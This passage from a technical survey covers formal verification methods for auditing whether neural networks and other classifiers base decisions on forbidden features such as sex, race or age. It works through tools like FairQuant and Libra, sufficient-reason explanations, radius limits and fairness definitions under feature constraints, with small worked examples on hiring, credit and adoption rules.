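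The first group is the useful one for an auditor. On the digits, FaVeX proved that about 327 of the 784 pixels could all change by up to 0.25 at once without affecting CNN-7's decision. If a watermark lay entirely within those pixels, no change of that size to the watermark could affect the decision. A watermark pixel in the second group does not prove bias, because the counterexample may also depend on changes to permitted pixels. In the small example, feature 8 was irrelevant while feature 7 was fixed, and got a counterexample only when feature 7 could vary too. To avoid this, the auditor would have to replace FaVeX's order with one that frees the forbidden pixels first.

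### Freeing many pixels with one bound

As Bob's admission showed, two features that are safe to free separately may not be safe to free together. Boumazouza and colleagues designed their tool, FAME, to free hundreds of pixels at once without making this mistake. For each competing class, FAME computes a linear formula that never underestimates how close that class can come to overtaking the predicted one. The formula gives the predicted class's guaranteed lead at the original input and the most that freeing each feature could reduce that lead. FAME can free a whole batch of features if, for every competing class, these maximum reductions add up to no more than the lead, because the decision then can't change.

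The paper gives an example with two competing classes and three features.

| Feature | Cost for class 1 (budget 10) | Cost for class 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME starts with feature 3, which uses the smallest share of its tightest budget, and then adds feature 1. Together they use 5 of the budget for class 1 and 11 of the budget for class 2, so both can be free. Adding feature 2 would bring the total for class 1 to 12, which is over budget. Because these amounts add up, a sound bound of this kind could never free both Bob's sex and his hometown.

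The budgets are conservative because the formula has to hold for every input in the region, so FAME works in rounds. It limits how many further features may vary at once, frees a batch, computes tighter bounds for the smaller region, and tries again. When no batch fits, it tests the remaining features one at a time. The final set is sufficient, but it may contain features that a more precise verifier could free. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore also tested a version that passes FAME's result to VeriX+ for a final reduction. They allowed changes of 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs.

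| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

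FAME was faster in all four cases, by a factor of 25 in the last one. The paper describes FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but they were about 6 percent larger for the fully connected traffic-sign network.

The most demanding test used ResNet-2B, a network with five convolutional layers and shortcuts that let signals skip some of them. It classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels, and the researchers allowed each pixel to change by 2/255, or about 0.008. VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only 5.5 pixels on average, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes per image. The full procedure adds the one-by-one tests, which can only free more pixels, yet the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for it and does not explain the drop. The explanations contain about 548 or 783 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on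 which figure is right. Either way, more than half of the image stays fixed, even for changes too small to see.

### Why a small radius misses the change that matters

All of these image results depend on the radius, which makes the guarantee useless for many forbidden features. In the college's rule, every feature is either 0 or 1. Scott, who has good grades, failed the exam and is male, would not have got in if he had been a woman. Nancy, who differs from him only in sex, is at a distance of 1, and no other possible application lies within a radius of 0.05 of his. The condition for a distance-restricted reason therefore holds for every set of features, including the empty set. That set contains no forbidden feature, so an auditor who applied Theorem 4 to it would clear a biased decision.

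The same would happen with a rule that admitted all men and no women. A verifier that treats sex as a continuous number would also check values such as 0.97, which no applicant has, but it would never check the other sex. If all features lie between 0 and 1, the radius has to be at least 1 to include the other sex, and a radius that large no longer restricts any feature.

Continuous features can cause the same error. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three numerical features, in which the class is 1 if

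0 < x1 < 2 and 4 × x1 ≥ x2 + x3,

and 0 otherwise. At the input where all three features are 1, the class is 1. If the changes to the features may add up to at most 1, {x1} is a sufficient reason, because x2 + x3 can't rise above 3. Over the full range, the only sufficient reason contains all three features. If x2 were forbidden, the restricted reason would appear to clear the decision, although raising x2 from 1 to 4 would reverse it.

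A verifier that searches only a small radius can still prove bias. If it finds a possible input there that differs from the original only in forbidden features and gets a different decision, the decision is biased, however the model behaves outside the radius. Failing to find one proves only that small changes to those features don't change the decision.

For the hospital, this means a certificate with a radius of 0.05 covers a watermark slightly brighter or darker than the one on the X-ray. It doesn't cover removing a white watermark from a black background, because that would change the pixels by nearly 1, four times the largest radius De Palma and colleagues used. The certificate covers removal only if the watermark is so faint that its pixels differ from the background by less than the radius.

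An auditor can use a different range for each feature. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that bounds like theirs also work if a 0-or-1 feature varies continuously from 0 to 1. A lender could let sex vary over this full range and allow only small changes to income and debt. A proof would then cover both sexes for every applicant whose finances are close to those of the person in question. The range also includes meaningless values such as 0.5, so a counterexample may not match any possible applicant, but this doesn't weaken a proof.

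The direct test for bias in one decision needs no radius, because the permitted features stay fixed. But if the forbidden feature is a watermark of several hundred pixels, the verifier must let each of those pixels vary over its full brightness range. The experiments on the large networks never used ranges that wide, so they do not show how often a verifier could give an answer in this test.

### The cost of full ranges

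On very small networks, researchers can let every free feature take any value in its range. They typically use mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't, and a solver searches through the combinations.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) measured how the time needed to compute explanations grows, using five tabular datasets with 9 to 25 features and networks with 16 ReLUs per hidden layer. The table gives the total time to explain a fixed set of test cases from the Australian credit-approval dataset, which has 14 features.

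| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Standard method | With three features sliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 32 s | 34 s |
| 3 | 48 | 150 s | 153 s |
| 4 | 64 | 6,156 s | 3,867 s |

Doubling the number of ReLUs made the standard method about 190 times slower. Slicing, the method the paper proposes, halves a feature's range and checks each half separately. If the decision holds in both halves, it holds over the whole range, and a counterexample in either half refutes it. Within a half, some neurons no longer need a case split. For example, suppose a neuron's input is 2 × x2 − x1, where x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The input can be anything from −0.3 to 0.8, so the solver has to consider both signs. In the upper half of x2's range, from 0.35 to 0.5, the input is never negative, so the solver can treat the neuron as a linear formula.

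Slicing three features creates eight smaller problems, which together do not always take less time to solve than the original. For networks with four hidden layers, slicing reduced the time by 37 percent on the Australian data and by 40 percent on a heart disease dataset, but increased it by 19 percent on a dataset about cars. It never reduced the time for the two-layer networks.

Gomes and colleagues try the quick range calculation from their two-input example before they call the MILP solver. If the ranges prove that a feature is irrelevant, they skip the solver. Otherwise, they pass the ranges to the solver, which settles the state of many neurons in advance. This method produces the same explanations as the standard one. For 64-pixel digit images, on a network with six layers of 12 neurons, the time for 180 explanations fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For 20 MNIST digits, on six layers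 of eight neurons, it fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image. On the simplest networks, the preparation took longer than it saved, and with four layers of eight neurons, the time for the MNIST digits rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds.

For a single image, the MNIST result gives the guarantee the hospital wanted, because the free pixels can take any brightness. But a network with a few dozen neurons is unlikely to read X-rays well. CNN-7 has thousands of times as many neurons, and FaVeX could handle it only because each pixel was allowed to change so little. Smaller networks are more realistic for lenders, whose models may have only a few dozen features.

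### Networks that add up their features

Instead of building a faster verifier, a developer can choose a network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

score = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

In the two-class case, the model approves an application if the score is at least 0. Each small network takes only one feature as input, so a verifier can compute separately how far each feature could lower the score.

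This makes the smallest sufficient reason easy to find, although finding it is the hardest of the three tasks for ordinary networks. Suppose an applicant's score is 5, and freeing each of the four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 4 and 6 respectively. Freeing the first two lowers the score by at most 3, so the application stays approved. Freeing any three could lower it by 7 or more, which would reverse the decision. The smallest reason therefore contains the last two features. Bassan and colleagues sort the features by their possible effect and then use a binary search to find how many the algorithm can free. After sorting, the number of calls to the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

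They compared this method with ordinary deletion, run in two orders. On a breast cancer dataset, the new method's reasons averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to find, while the better deletion order gave 16.3 features and took 637 seconds. On a credit dataset, both methods found reasons with about 3.8 features, but the new one took 133 seconds and deletion took 408. On FICO HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, the new method found smaller reasons than deletion (5.6 features instead of 9.5) but took longer (318 seconds instead of 250). The new method's reasons hold only within a chosen distance of the input, so an auditor would have to let the forbidden features vary over their full range.

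The researchers also replaced every verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds per explanation and produced even smaller sets. But when they checked the sets afterwards, only 31 percent for the credit data and 25 percent for the home-equity data were sufficient. The samples had missed narrow dips in the small networks' outputs, and a forbidden feature could have its effect in such a dip.

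Checking one decision for bias is even simpler in an additive model. The auditor finds the most that changing each forbidden feature could lower the applicant's score, adds up these losses, and compares the total with the score. If the forbidden features are all 0 or 1, this means running each forbidden feature's small network twice. However, additive models can't represent every rule. For instance, no additive model can approve exactly those applicants who have one of two features but not both.

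### Transformers and text

Current large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any of these networks; CNN-7 has 17.2 million. They are also transformers, which multiply together quantities computed from the input. Once a verifier has fixed whether each neuron in a ReLU network is active, only linear formulas remain, but in a transformer these products would remain too. De Palma and colleagues think that extending their explanations to other architectures will require further progress in verification, and that text may require substantial changes to the method.

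A radius is also hard to interpret for text. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and there may be no other word within a small distance of it. A certificate limited to that distance would then not cover replacing even one word, just as a radius of 0.05 around Scott's application includes no other applicant. Formal reasons for text classifiers, discussed in a later section, avoid this problem only if they allow the free words to change to other actual words.

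## Testing the whole network without explanations

The search described earlier for boosted trees also works on neural networks. It looks for two inputs with the same permitted features but different decisions, and it doesn't depend on a radius.

### Joining two copies

The search requires two copies of the network that share the permitted features. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) builds the pair as one larger network, with no connections between the two halves after the input layer, and compares their decisions at the end. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), checking whether the two halves can disagree takes only a constant number of extra nodes and is in theory no harder than the standard problems that verifiers already handle. But the joined network has twice as many neurons, so a verifier may have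 to check many more cases.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a small hiring network as an example. Its inputs are an interview score s from 1 to 5, gender g (0 for women and 1 for men) and years of experience y from 0 to 5. Gender is forbidden. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2y) and h2 = ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4y)

output = 0.2 × h1 − h2,

and hires the applicant if the output is above 0.

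The input to h1 is always positive, so only h2 needs a case split. If h2 is active in both copies, the outputs are

woman: 0.6s − 0.16y

man: 0.6s − 0.16y − 0.6.

The man's output is 0.6 lower, so the decisions differ whenever the woman's output is above 0 but no higher than 0.6. With an interview score of 1 and three years of experience, for example, the woman's output is 0.12 and the man's is −0.48. This pair is enough to prove that the network is biased. The example is small enough to work out all 30 combinations of score and experience:

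| Interview score | 0 to 3 years | 4 or 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only the woman is hired | neither is hired |
| 2 | both are hired | only the woman is hired |
| 3, 4 or 5 | both are hired | both are hired |

Six of the 30 pairs get different decisions. The other 24, or 80 percent, do not depend on gender.

### Certifying one box at a time

Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, measures how much of the input space is free of bias, whereas a tool that stops at the first counterexample would show only that the hiring network is biased. FairQuant divides the input space into boxes, which are ranges of the permitted features, and computes bounds on the network's output for women and for men in each box. If both outputs are always above 0, or both always below 0, gender never changes the decision in that box. If one is always above 0 and the other always below, every decision in the box is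 biased. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the box and repeats the check on the smaller boxes.

For the whole hiring network, the bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, which don't show whether gender changes any decision. FairQuant then puts interview scores of 4 and 5 in a separate box. Every output in that box is at least 1.0, so the network hires everyone in it. This certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40 percent of the space. Splitting off a score of 3 certifies another 20 percent. The remaining box contains all six biased pairs and six unbiased ones, so FairQuant would have to split it further, by score and experience, to reach the true figure of 80 percent.

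The tool has to split only on permitted features. If age were forbidden and the tool put applicants under 40 in one box and older applicants in another, it would compare applicants only with others in the same age group. It could then certify both boxes even if the network rejected everyone over 40.

### What the tools have decided

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) introduced Libra, an early tool of this kind. Libra splits the input space into boxes until each has few undecided ReLUs, then works backward from each class to find the inputs that lead to it. Suppose a bank denies requests above 10,000 from people over 60 and approves all others. If we drop age from both descriptions, amounts above 10,000 appear under both "denied" and "approved", so those are exactly the amounts for which age affects the decision.

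Urban and colleagues tested Libra on networks trained on the Adult income data, with gender as the forbidden feature. The table compares the whole input space with a small part of it that covers white, single, blue-collar, private-sector workers aged 53.5 or younger. The times are for one of the three bounding methods they tried.

| Hidden neurons | Share of the whole space analyzed | Time | Share of the small part analyzed | Time |
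|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1.5 hours | 100% | 3 minutes |
| 80 | 61.4% | 10.4 hours | 99.96% | 3 minutes |
| 320 | 24.3% | 9.7 hours | 99.94% | 4 minutes |
| 1,280 | no result | over 13 hours | 99.95% | 25 minutes |

The small part makes up 0.009 percent of the space. Urban and colleagues conclude that the running time depends more on the size of the space than on the size of the network.

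Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, instead gave the joined network to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. Within 30 hours per network, Z3 settled only one of 25 networks trained on bank marketing, German credit and Adult data. Their tool, Fairify, first divides the space into hundreds or thousands of boxes. Within a small box, many ReLUs always output 0, so Fairify can remove them before it calls the solver. It settled 19 of the networks within 30 minutes each, and three more when allowed an hour. All 22 answers were counterexamples. In one, two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week get different predictions although, according to the paper, they differ only in race.

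If the solver runs out of time on a box, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive on 1,000 simulated inputs and had low values. Such a neuron might become active on some other input, so a certificate obtained this way covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead of the original. Otherwise, the developer would have to prove that the two always agree, which may be just as hard. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that several provers all timed out when comparing the outputs of two networks.

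FairQuant's quick bounds let it handle much larger networks. Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and seven new ones trained on Compas data. They gave FairQuant and Fairify 30 minutes per network.

| Dataset and forbidden feature | Inputs | Networks | Most hidden neurons | Space certified by Fairify | Space certified by FairQuant | Longest FairQuant run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
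| Bank marketing, age | 16 | 8 | 300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 71 seconds |
| German credit, age | 20 | 5 | 124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Adult, gender | 13 | 12 | 200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 8 minutes |
| Compas, race | 6 | 7 | 10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 101 seconds |

The Compas networks are by far the largest, yet FairQuant settled every part of their input space, probably because they have only six inputs. This fits Urban and colleagues' conclusion.

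FairQuant found biased pairs in all 32 networks, so none could receive a whole-model certificate. Nearly all of Ignatiev and colleagues' boosted trees failed as well. Urban and colleagues found bias even when the training data did not reward the use of the forbidden feature. They kept the largest age group in the German credit data and copied its records for every other age group, with the same outcomes, so that age carried no information. In the resulting networks, age-dependent decisions on credit requests above 1,000 euros still took up a median of about 6.7 percent of the input space. When the researchers added bias against older applicants to the data, the median was 23.4 percent. Balanced data can therefore reduce a network's dependence on a feature, but it does not guarantee that the network will ignore it.

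Later tools mostly find counterexamples faster or check a narrower claim. HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025), describes the joined network with MILP constraints instead of an SMT formula. Within the same time limit, it found more biased pairs than Fairify in 17 of 20 cases, including five where Fairify found none. The fairness tool in *NNV3* (2026) checks one person at a time, so its certificates cover single decisions rather than the whole network. It verified 87 to 89 percent of the sampled people for two small Adult networks, taking less than a second per person.

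Complete proofs are rarer. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) tested four networks by joining two copies of each and passing the pair to an existing verifier. It proved properties, including fairness, over the whole input space in some cases and found counterexamples in others. It checked only decisions that the network makes with enough confidence. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies the same restriction to networks built from logic gates, which translate directly into Boolean formulas.

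This restriction can exclude the biased decisions, because a small effect from a forbidden feature changes the result only for applicants near the threshold. In the hiring network, all 12 biased decisions have outputs within 0.6 of the threshold. A query limited to outputs farther than that would return a proof of fairness, even though the network treats six of the 30 pairs differently.

### What "independent on 80 percent" means

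A partial certificate proves that the network ignores the forbidden feature within the boxes it covers. If the hiring network's certificate covers interview scores of 3 and above, gender cannot change the decision for any applicant with such a score. But the percentage attached to a certificate is easy to misread.

First, the uncertified part is not necessarily biased. Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose two inputs are the requested credit amount and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. Libra finds that age makes no difference to the decision for amounts below 0.54 but can change it for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75. It leaves out amounts above 0.75 because they would exceed its computing budget. The result is 54 percent certified, 21 percent biased and 25 percent unknown. From the first number alone, a reader could not tell whether the rest was biased or unexamined.

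Once a box is small enough, FairQuant samples up to ten inputs, and if one of them reveals bias, it stops splitting and counts the whole box as undecided. More splitting could certify more of the space, but may not certify all of it, because FairQuant certifies a box only if everyone in it gets the same decision. With continuous features, some boxes will normally contain the boundary between approval and refusal, so the tool would fall short of 100 percent even for a network that ignores the forbidden feature. A proof for the whole space has to compare the two copies on the same permitted values, as the joined network does.

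Second, the percentage counts possible inputs rather than people, so each of the 30 combinations in the hiring example has the same weight. None of the decisions would be biased if every real applicant scored at least 3, but all of them would be if every applicant scored 1 and had no more than three years of experience. Libra and FairQuant can both weight inputs by an estimate of how common each one is, but the result is then only as accurate as the estimate.

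Another approach is to measure the share of actual decisions that change when the protected attributes change. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that this share was 8.0 percent for a model's decisions on Adult records and 2.7 percent on Compas records. An employer could use such a figure to estimate how many past applicants were affected, but it doesn't guarantee that the next applicant's decision will be unaffected. A partial certificate does, if that applicant falls in a certified box.

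The list of certified boxes is therefore more useful than the percentage. Like the college with its sufficient reasons, an employer could check whether an applicant's permitted features fall within the listed ranges and use the network only if they do.

For models made of many decision trees, *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures what percentage of the input space is sensitive to chosen features. It reports that percentage within a certified margin of error and at a stated confidence level. This makes the figure more reliable, but it is still a percentage of the input space.

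### Guarantees by construction

A developer can avoid the search by withholding the forbidden feature from the model. Two applicants with the same permitted features then give the model identical inputs, so they get the same decision, as long as the model does not choose at random. This proves whole-model independence for a network of any size, without a verifier.

The same argument works if a network still has the forbidden input but no path of nonzero connections leads from it to the output. A program can check this quickly by tracing the connections. In Shi and colleagues' digit network, for example, no filter reaches the border pixels. In an additive model, the developer can delete the forbidden feature's small network and keep the others.

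The check can prove that the network ignores a feature, but not that it uses one. Even if a path connects the feature to the output, its effects may cancel or be too small to change any decision. The check also has to cover every step between the application form and the decision. If earlier software adjusts a test score by gender, gender can still affect the decision after the gender column is removed from the network.

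A model's decisions can depend on how a feature is removed. If the employer deletes the gender input from the hiring network without retraining it, everyone gets the decision that the network used to give women, so the men in the six biased pairs are now hired. If the employer instead sets the input to 1 for everyone, the women in those pairs are now rejected. Both versions are independent of gender, so the proof is no reason to prefer either. Retraining without the gender column would produce a third version, whose accuracy the developer would have to test.

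Another approach keeps the feature during training but constrains how the network learns. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from a provably fair network and trains it with a procedure designed to keep it fair, according to the abstract published by the conference SPLASH (2025). The procedure relies on randomized response, which sometimes replaces a sensitive value with a random one. The researchers prove that this preserves fairness throughout training, and they say it is much more efficient than running a verifier during training. But the abstract describes the resulting models as "empirically fair", so an auditor who needs a certificate for a particular network should still run the two-input search on it.

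### When removal is not an option

The owner of a model already in use can still set the forbidden input to a constant for future applicants. But this doesn't show whether the original model used that input in past decisions, so someone rejected last year needs a test of that model. A regulator or outside auditor may also have no authority to change the model, and can only examine it as it is.

Sometimes a model may use a feature for one purpose but not for another. Urban and colleagues describe a credit model that must ignore age below a threshold but may use it above that threshold, where larger requests have a lower chance of approval. Deleting the age column would also prevent the permitted use. The two-input search can express the rule directly if both copies can take any age below the threshold and none above it.

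The US credit rule described earlier similarly allows some scoring systems to use age as long as it does not count against elderly applicants. An auditor could give one copy an elderly applicant's age and the other a younger one, then check whether the network can refuse the elderly applicant while approving the younger one. Approving an elderly applicant because of their age would not violate this condition. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* discusses a related one-directional requirement in credit scoring, that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises, and shows that robustness verifiers can check it.

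Other forbidden information isn't in a column that can be deleted. A hospital can black out a watermark that always appears in the same corner of an X-ray, and the diagnosis then cannot depend on those pixels. If the watermark can appear anywhere, blacking out every possible position would black out the whole X-ray. The two-input search has the same problem because it needs to know which pixels to hold fixed. Deleting a column also leaves its proxies in place. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) gives the example of zip codes, which correlate with race because of segregation.

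### Choosing between the three routes

The table compares explanations, the two-input search and guarantees by construction.

| | Sufficient reasons | Two-input search | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What success proves | one decision is unbiased, as are all others that match the reason | every decision is unbiased, or every decision in the certified boxes | every decision is unbiased |
| Main cost | about one verifier call per feature for each decision | one large query per model, or many small ones | possible loss of accuracy |
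| What failure shows | the decision is biased, if the verifier found a counterexample while freeing only forbidden features | two inputs that prove the model is biased | only that a path exists |

Network size alone is a poor basis for choosing between the first two. De Palma and colleagues explained decisions of networks with about 230,000 ReLUs, but their guarantees covered only small changes to one image. FairQuant was used on networks with at most 10,000 neurons, and it covered every value of the forbidden feature for every applicant in a certified box. It could do this because its networks had no more than 20 inputs, while the images had hundreds of pixels.

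If a developer can remove the feature and accept the loss of accuracy, construction is the easiest way to certify the whole model, and almost the only one that has worked on large networks. Nearly all the networks trained with the forbidden feature in these experiments turned out to use it, so the two-input search has mostly proved bias.

An existing verifier can find a pair within seconds, as α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, did when Kim and colleagues gave it a joined network. A pair shows that the model is biased but not how many people the bias affects. The developer can then use FairQuant to find the boxes where the forbidden feature makes no difference, and run the model on past applications with that feature changed to find the people whose decisions depended on it. For everyone else, a sufficient reason without forbidden features can show which permitted features guaranteed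 the decision. For example, the hiring network rejects a man with an interview score of 1 and five years of experience, and it would also have rejected a woman with the same record. His sufficient reason includes both his score and his experience, because the network would have hired a woman with the same score and three years of experience, or a man with the same experience and a score of 3.

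## When some combinations of features cannot occur

The certificates so far cover every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have. Cooper and Bousdira give the example of a rule that offers a free training course to anyone who is neither employed nor on maternity leave. Only employed people can take maternity leave, so in practice the rule offers the course to everyone who is unemployed. Suppose that maternity leave is a forbidden feature and that an auditor tests the decision on an unemployed applicant who is not on leave. If the auditor changes only the leave, the rule refuses the course and the decision looks biased, but only because the applicant is being compared with an unemployed person on maternity leave, who cannot exist.

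A constraint is a rule that makes some combinations of feature values impossible. Many constraints come from the way developers encode data. A common method, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own true-or-false feature, and exactly one of these features is true for each person. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a company awards bonuses using the features male (M), female (F) and goals achieved (A). M and F are forbidden, and the company assumes that every employee is either male or female but not both. Its trained model gives a bonus

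if (M and A) or (F and A).

A two-input search could return the following pair of employees as proof of bias. Both achieved their goals, but one is male and gets the bonus, while the other is neither male nor female and does not. Under the company's assumption, the second employee cannot exist. Among the possible inputs, everyone who achieved their goals gets the bonus, so the model is fair. If Ignatiev and colleagues' results for boosted trees include any pairs in which a person has two races, those pairs would be false alarms of the same kind.

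One-hot encoding can also hide bias. Suppose the company gives the bonus only to men who achieved their goals. No two possible employees differ in M alone, because a change in M requires a change in F. An auditor who excludes impossible inputs and then changes one forbidden feature at a time will find no pairs to compare and will clear a biased model. Changing one forbidden feature at a time is enough to check a whole model only if every intermediate input between two people who differ only in forbidden features is possible.

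### Reasons that cover only possible inputs

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat a classifier as undefined on impossible inputs. Write C for the set of possible inputs. A set S is then sufficient for the decision on v when

for all x in C: if x_S = v_S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The deletion algorithm still finds a sufficient reason, as long as the verifier accepts only possible inputs as counterexamples. With fewer counterexamples, the algorithm can often free more features. Every reason that is sufficient for all inputs contains one that is sufficient for the possible inputs. In the training course example, {not employed, not on leave} shrinks to {not employed}, which no longer includes the forbidden feature.

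Existing tools can compute these reasons if the user first changes the classifier so that every impossible input gets the decision being explained. If impossible inputs get the opposite decision instead, each reason must also rule them out. Gorji and Rubin compared the options on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. For one patient, the reason without constraints included "not in age group 6" and "not in age group 7". With the one-hot constraints, "in age group 1" could replace both. When impossible inputs got the opposite decision, the only reason also listed the categories that the patient did not belong to.

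Constraints can increase the number of reasons even as they shorten some reasons. For one finished game of tic-tac-toe, Gorji and Rubin found 8 reasons without constraints, 11 after ruling out squares that contain both an X and an O, and 46 after also requiring the players to take turns.

### Reasons that depend on the constraint

Under this definition, a reason without forbidden features no longer guarantees that a decision is unbiased. Cooper and Bousdira consider a country where only women can take three months of parental leave. Suppose a company gives a bonus to every man and no woman, and sex is the forbidden feature. A woman who has taken the leave gets no bonus. The decision about her passes the direct test, because no man can have the same permitted features. Although the company's rule depends only on sex, the decision also has a sufficient reason without forbidden features, {leave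 taken}, because everyone who has taken the leave is a woman.

To exclude such reasons, Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, compare the inputs that different reasons cover. For a decision on v, reason A subsumes reason B when every possible input that matches B also matches A:

for all x in C: if x_B = v_B, then x_A = v_A.

A strictly subsumes B if A also covers some possible input that B does not. Without constraints, this happens only when A is a proper subset of B, which minimality already rules out. With constraints, {woman} strictly subsumes {leave taken}, because it also covers women who have not taken the leave. Cooper and Amgoud keep only the most general reasons, those that no other reason strictly subsumes. For the woman's decision, the only such reason is {woman}. Cooper and Bousdira therefore call the decision unfair, even though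 no possible pair of employees could prove it.

Without this rule, misleading reasons can far outnumber the informative one. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the model returns the value of its last feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least half of the others are. With 21 features, the threshold is ten of the other 20. If all features are true, every set of ten of the first 20 is a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 reasons. The last feature by itself is also a sufficient reason, and it strictly subsumes all the others. If the last feature were forbidden, an auditor could collect 184,756 reasons that omit it, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

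Cooper and Bousdira's adoption example is less obvious. An agency decides whether a couple may adopt a child by using three features: whether the child and the first parent are of the same race (S1), whether the child and the second parent are (S2), and whether the parents are (P). Only P is forbidden, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The agency approves the couple

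if (S1 and S2) or (not S1 and not S2 and P).

If any two of these features are true, all three people are of the same race, so the third feature must be true as well. This leaves five possible inputs:

| Child and first parent (S1) | Child and second parent (S2) | Parents (P) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | approve |
| different | different | same | approve |
| different | different | different | reject |
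| same | different | different | reject |
| different | same | different | reject |

The agency approves a couple exactly when the parents share a race. But if an auditor ignores the constraint, the approval in the first row has only one sufficient reason, {S1, S2}, which contains no forbidden feature. Once the auditor includes the constraint, {P} is sufficient too. It strictly subsumes {S1, S2} because it also covers the second row, so the approval is biased.

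A search of the whole model would expose this rule because the second and third rows differ only in P. No such pair exists for the couple in the first row.

### Three definitions for a whole model

Cooper and Bousdira extend these ideas from single decisions to whole models. They define three standards, which apply to all possible inputs:

- Universal fairness: every most general reason for every decision is free of forbidden features.
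- Existential fairness: every decision has at least one most general reason that is free of forbidden features.
- Constrained unawareness: no two possible inputs with the same permitted features get different decisions.

Constrained unawareness is whole-model independence applied only to inputs that can occur. Cooper and Bousdira prove that a model meets this standard exactly when we could assign decisions to the impossible inputs so that the model ignores the forbidden features on every input.

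A universally fair model is also existentially fair, because every decision has at least one most general reason. An existentially fair model also satisfies constrained unawareness, because when a reason contains only permitted features, those features determine the decision. However, an existentially fair model may not be universally fair, and a model that satisfies constrained unawareness may not be existentially fair.

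Suppose the adoption agency switches to the rule "S1 and S2". Every decision now has a most general reason with only permitted features. However, the agency rejects every mixed-race couple, because a child cannot be the same race as two parents of different races. So {not P} is also a most general reason for each of these rejections, and the model is existentially but not universally fair. The rule "S1 or S2" is universally fair. Cooper and Bousdira think the choice between the two standards should depend on the application, but they point out that some constraints are so strong that only trivial models are universally fair.

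A model can satisfy constrained unawareness and still base its decisions entirely on a forbidden feature. Suppose that the forbidden feature X is true if and only if exactly one of the permitted features Y and Z is true, and that the model returns X. Each setting of Y and Z allows only one value of X, so no two possible inputs have the same permitted features, and the model trivially satisfies constrained unawareness. But {X} covers two possible inputs with the same decision, while {Y, Z} covers only one. {X} is therefore the only most general reason for each decision, so the model is not existentially fair.

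Cooper and Bousdira also give a more realistic case, in which a company decides who may work from home. The forbidden feature is sex, and the other three are part-time work, recent parental leave before the birth and recent parental leave after it. The company allows home working for anyone who took either kind of leave, except part-time employees who took both. Under its leave policy, women take both kinds or neither, and part-time men cannot take both.

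| Employee | No leave | One kind of leave | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, full-time | refuse | impossible | allow |
| Woman, part-time | refuse | impossible | refuse |
| Man, full-time | refuse | allow | allow |
| Man, part-time | refuse | allow | impossible |

Sex does not appear in the rule, so the rule satisfies constrained unawareness. But its exception for part-time employees applies only to women. For a part-time woman who took both kinds of leave, {part-time, leave before, leave after} is a sufficient reason for the refusal. {woman, part-time} strictly subsumes this reason, because the company refuses all part-time women, including those who took no leave. Her only most general reason is therefore {woman, part-time}, so the model is not existentially fair.

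The company could object that this reason combines two separate refusals. It refuses part-time women without leave because it refuses everyone without leave, and it refuses this woman because she took both kinds of leave. That is how the rule works, but Cooper and Bousdira's definition depends only on who gets which decision. Under this policy, no part-time woman can work from home, while part-time men can if they take leave.

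### When the three definitions agree

The differences disappear if no constraint links forbidden features to permitted ones. It is enough to prove that constrained unawareness then implies universal fairness.

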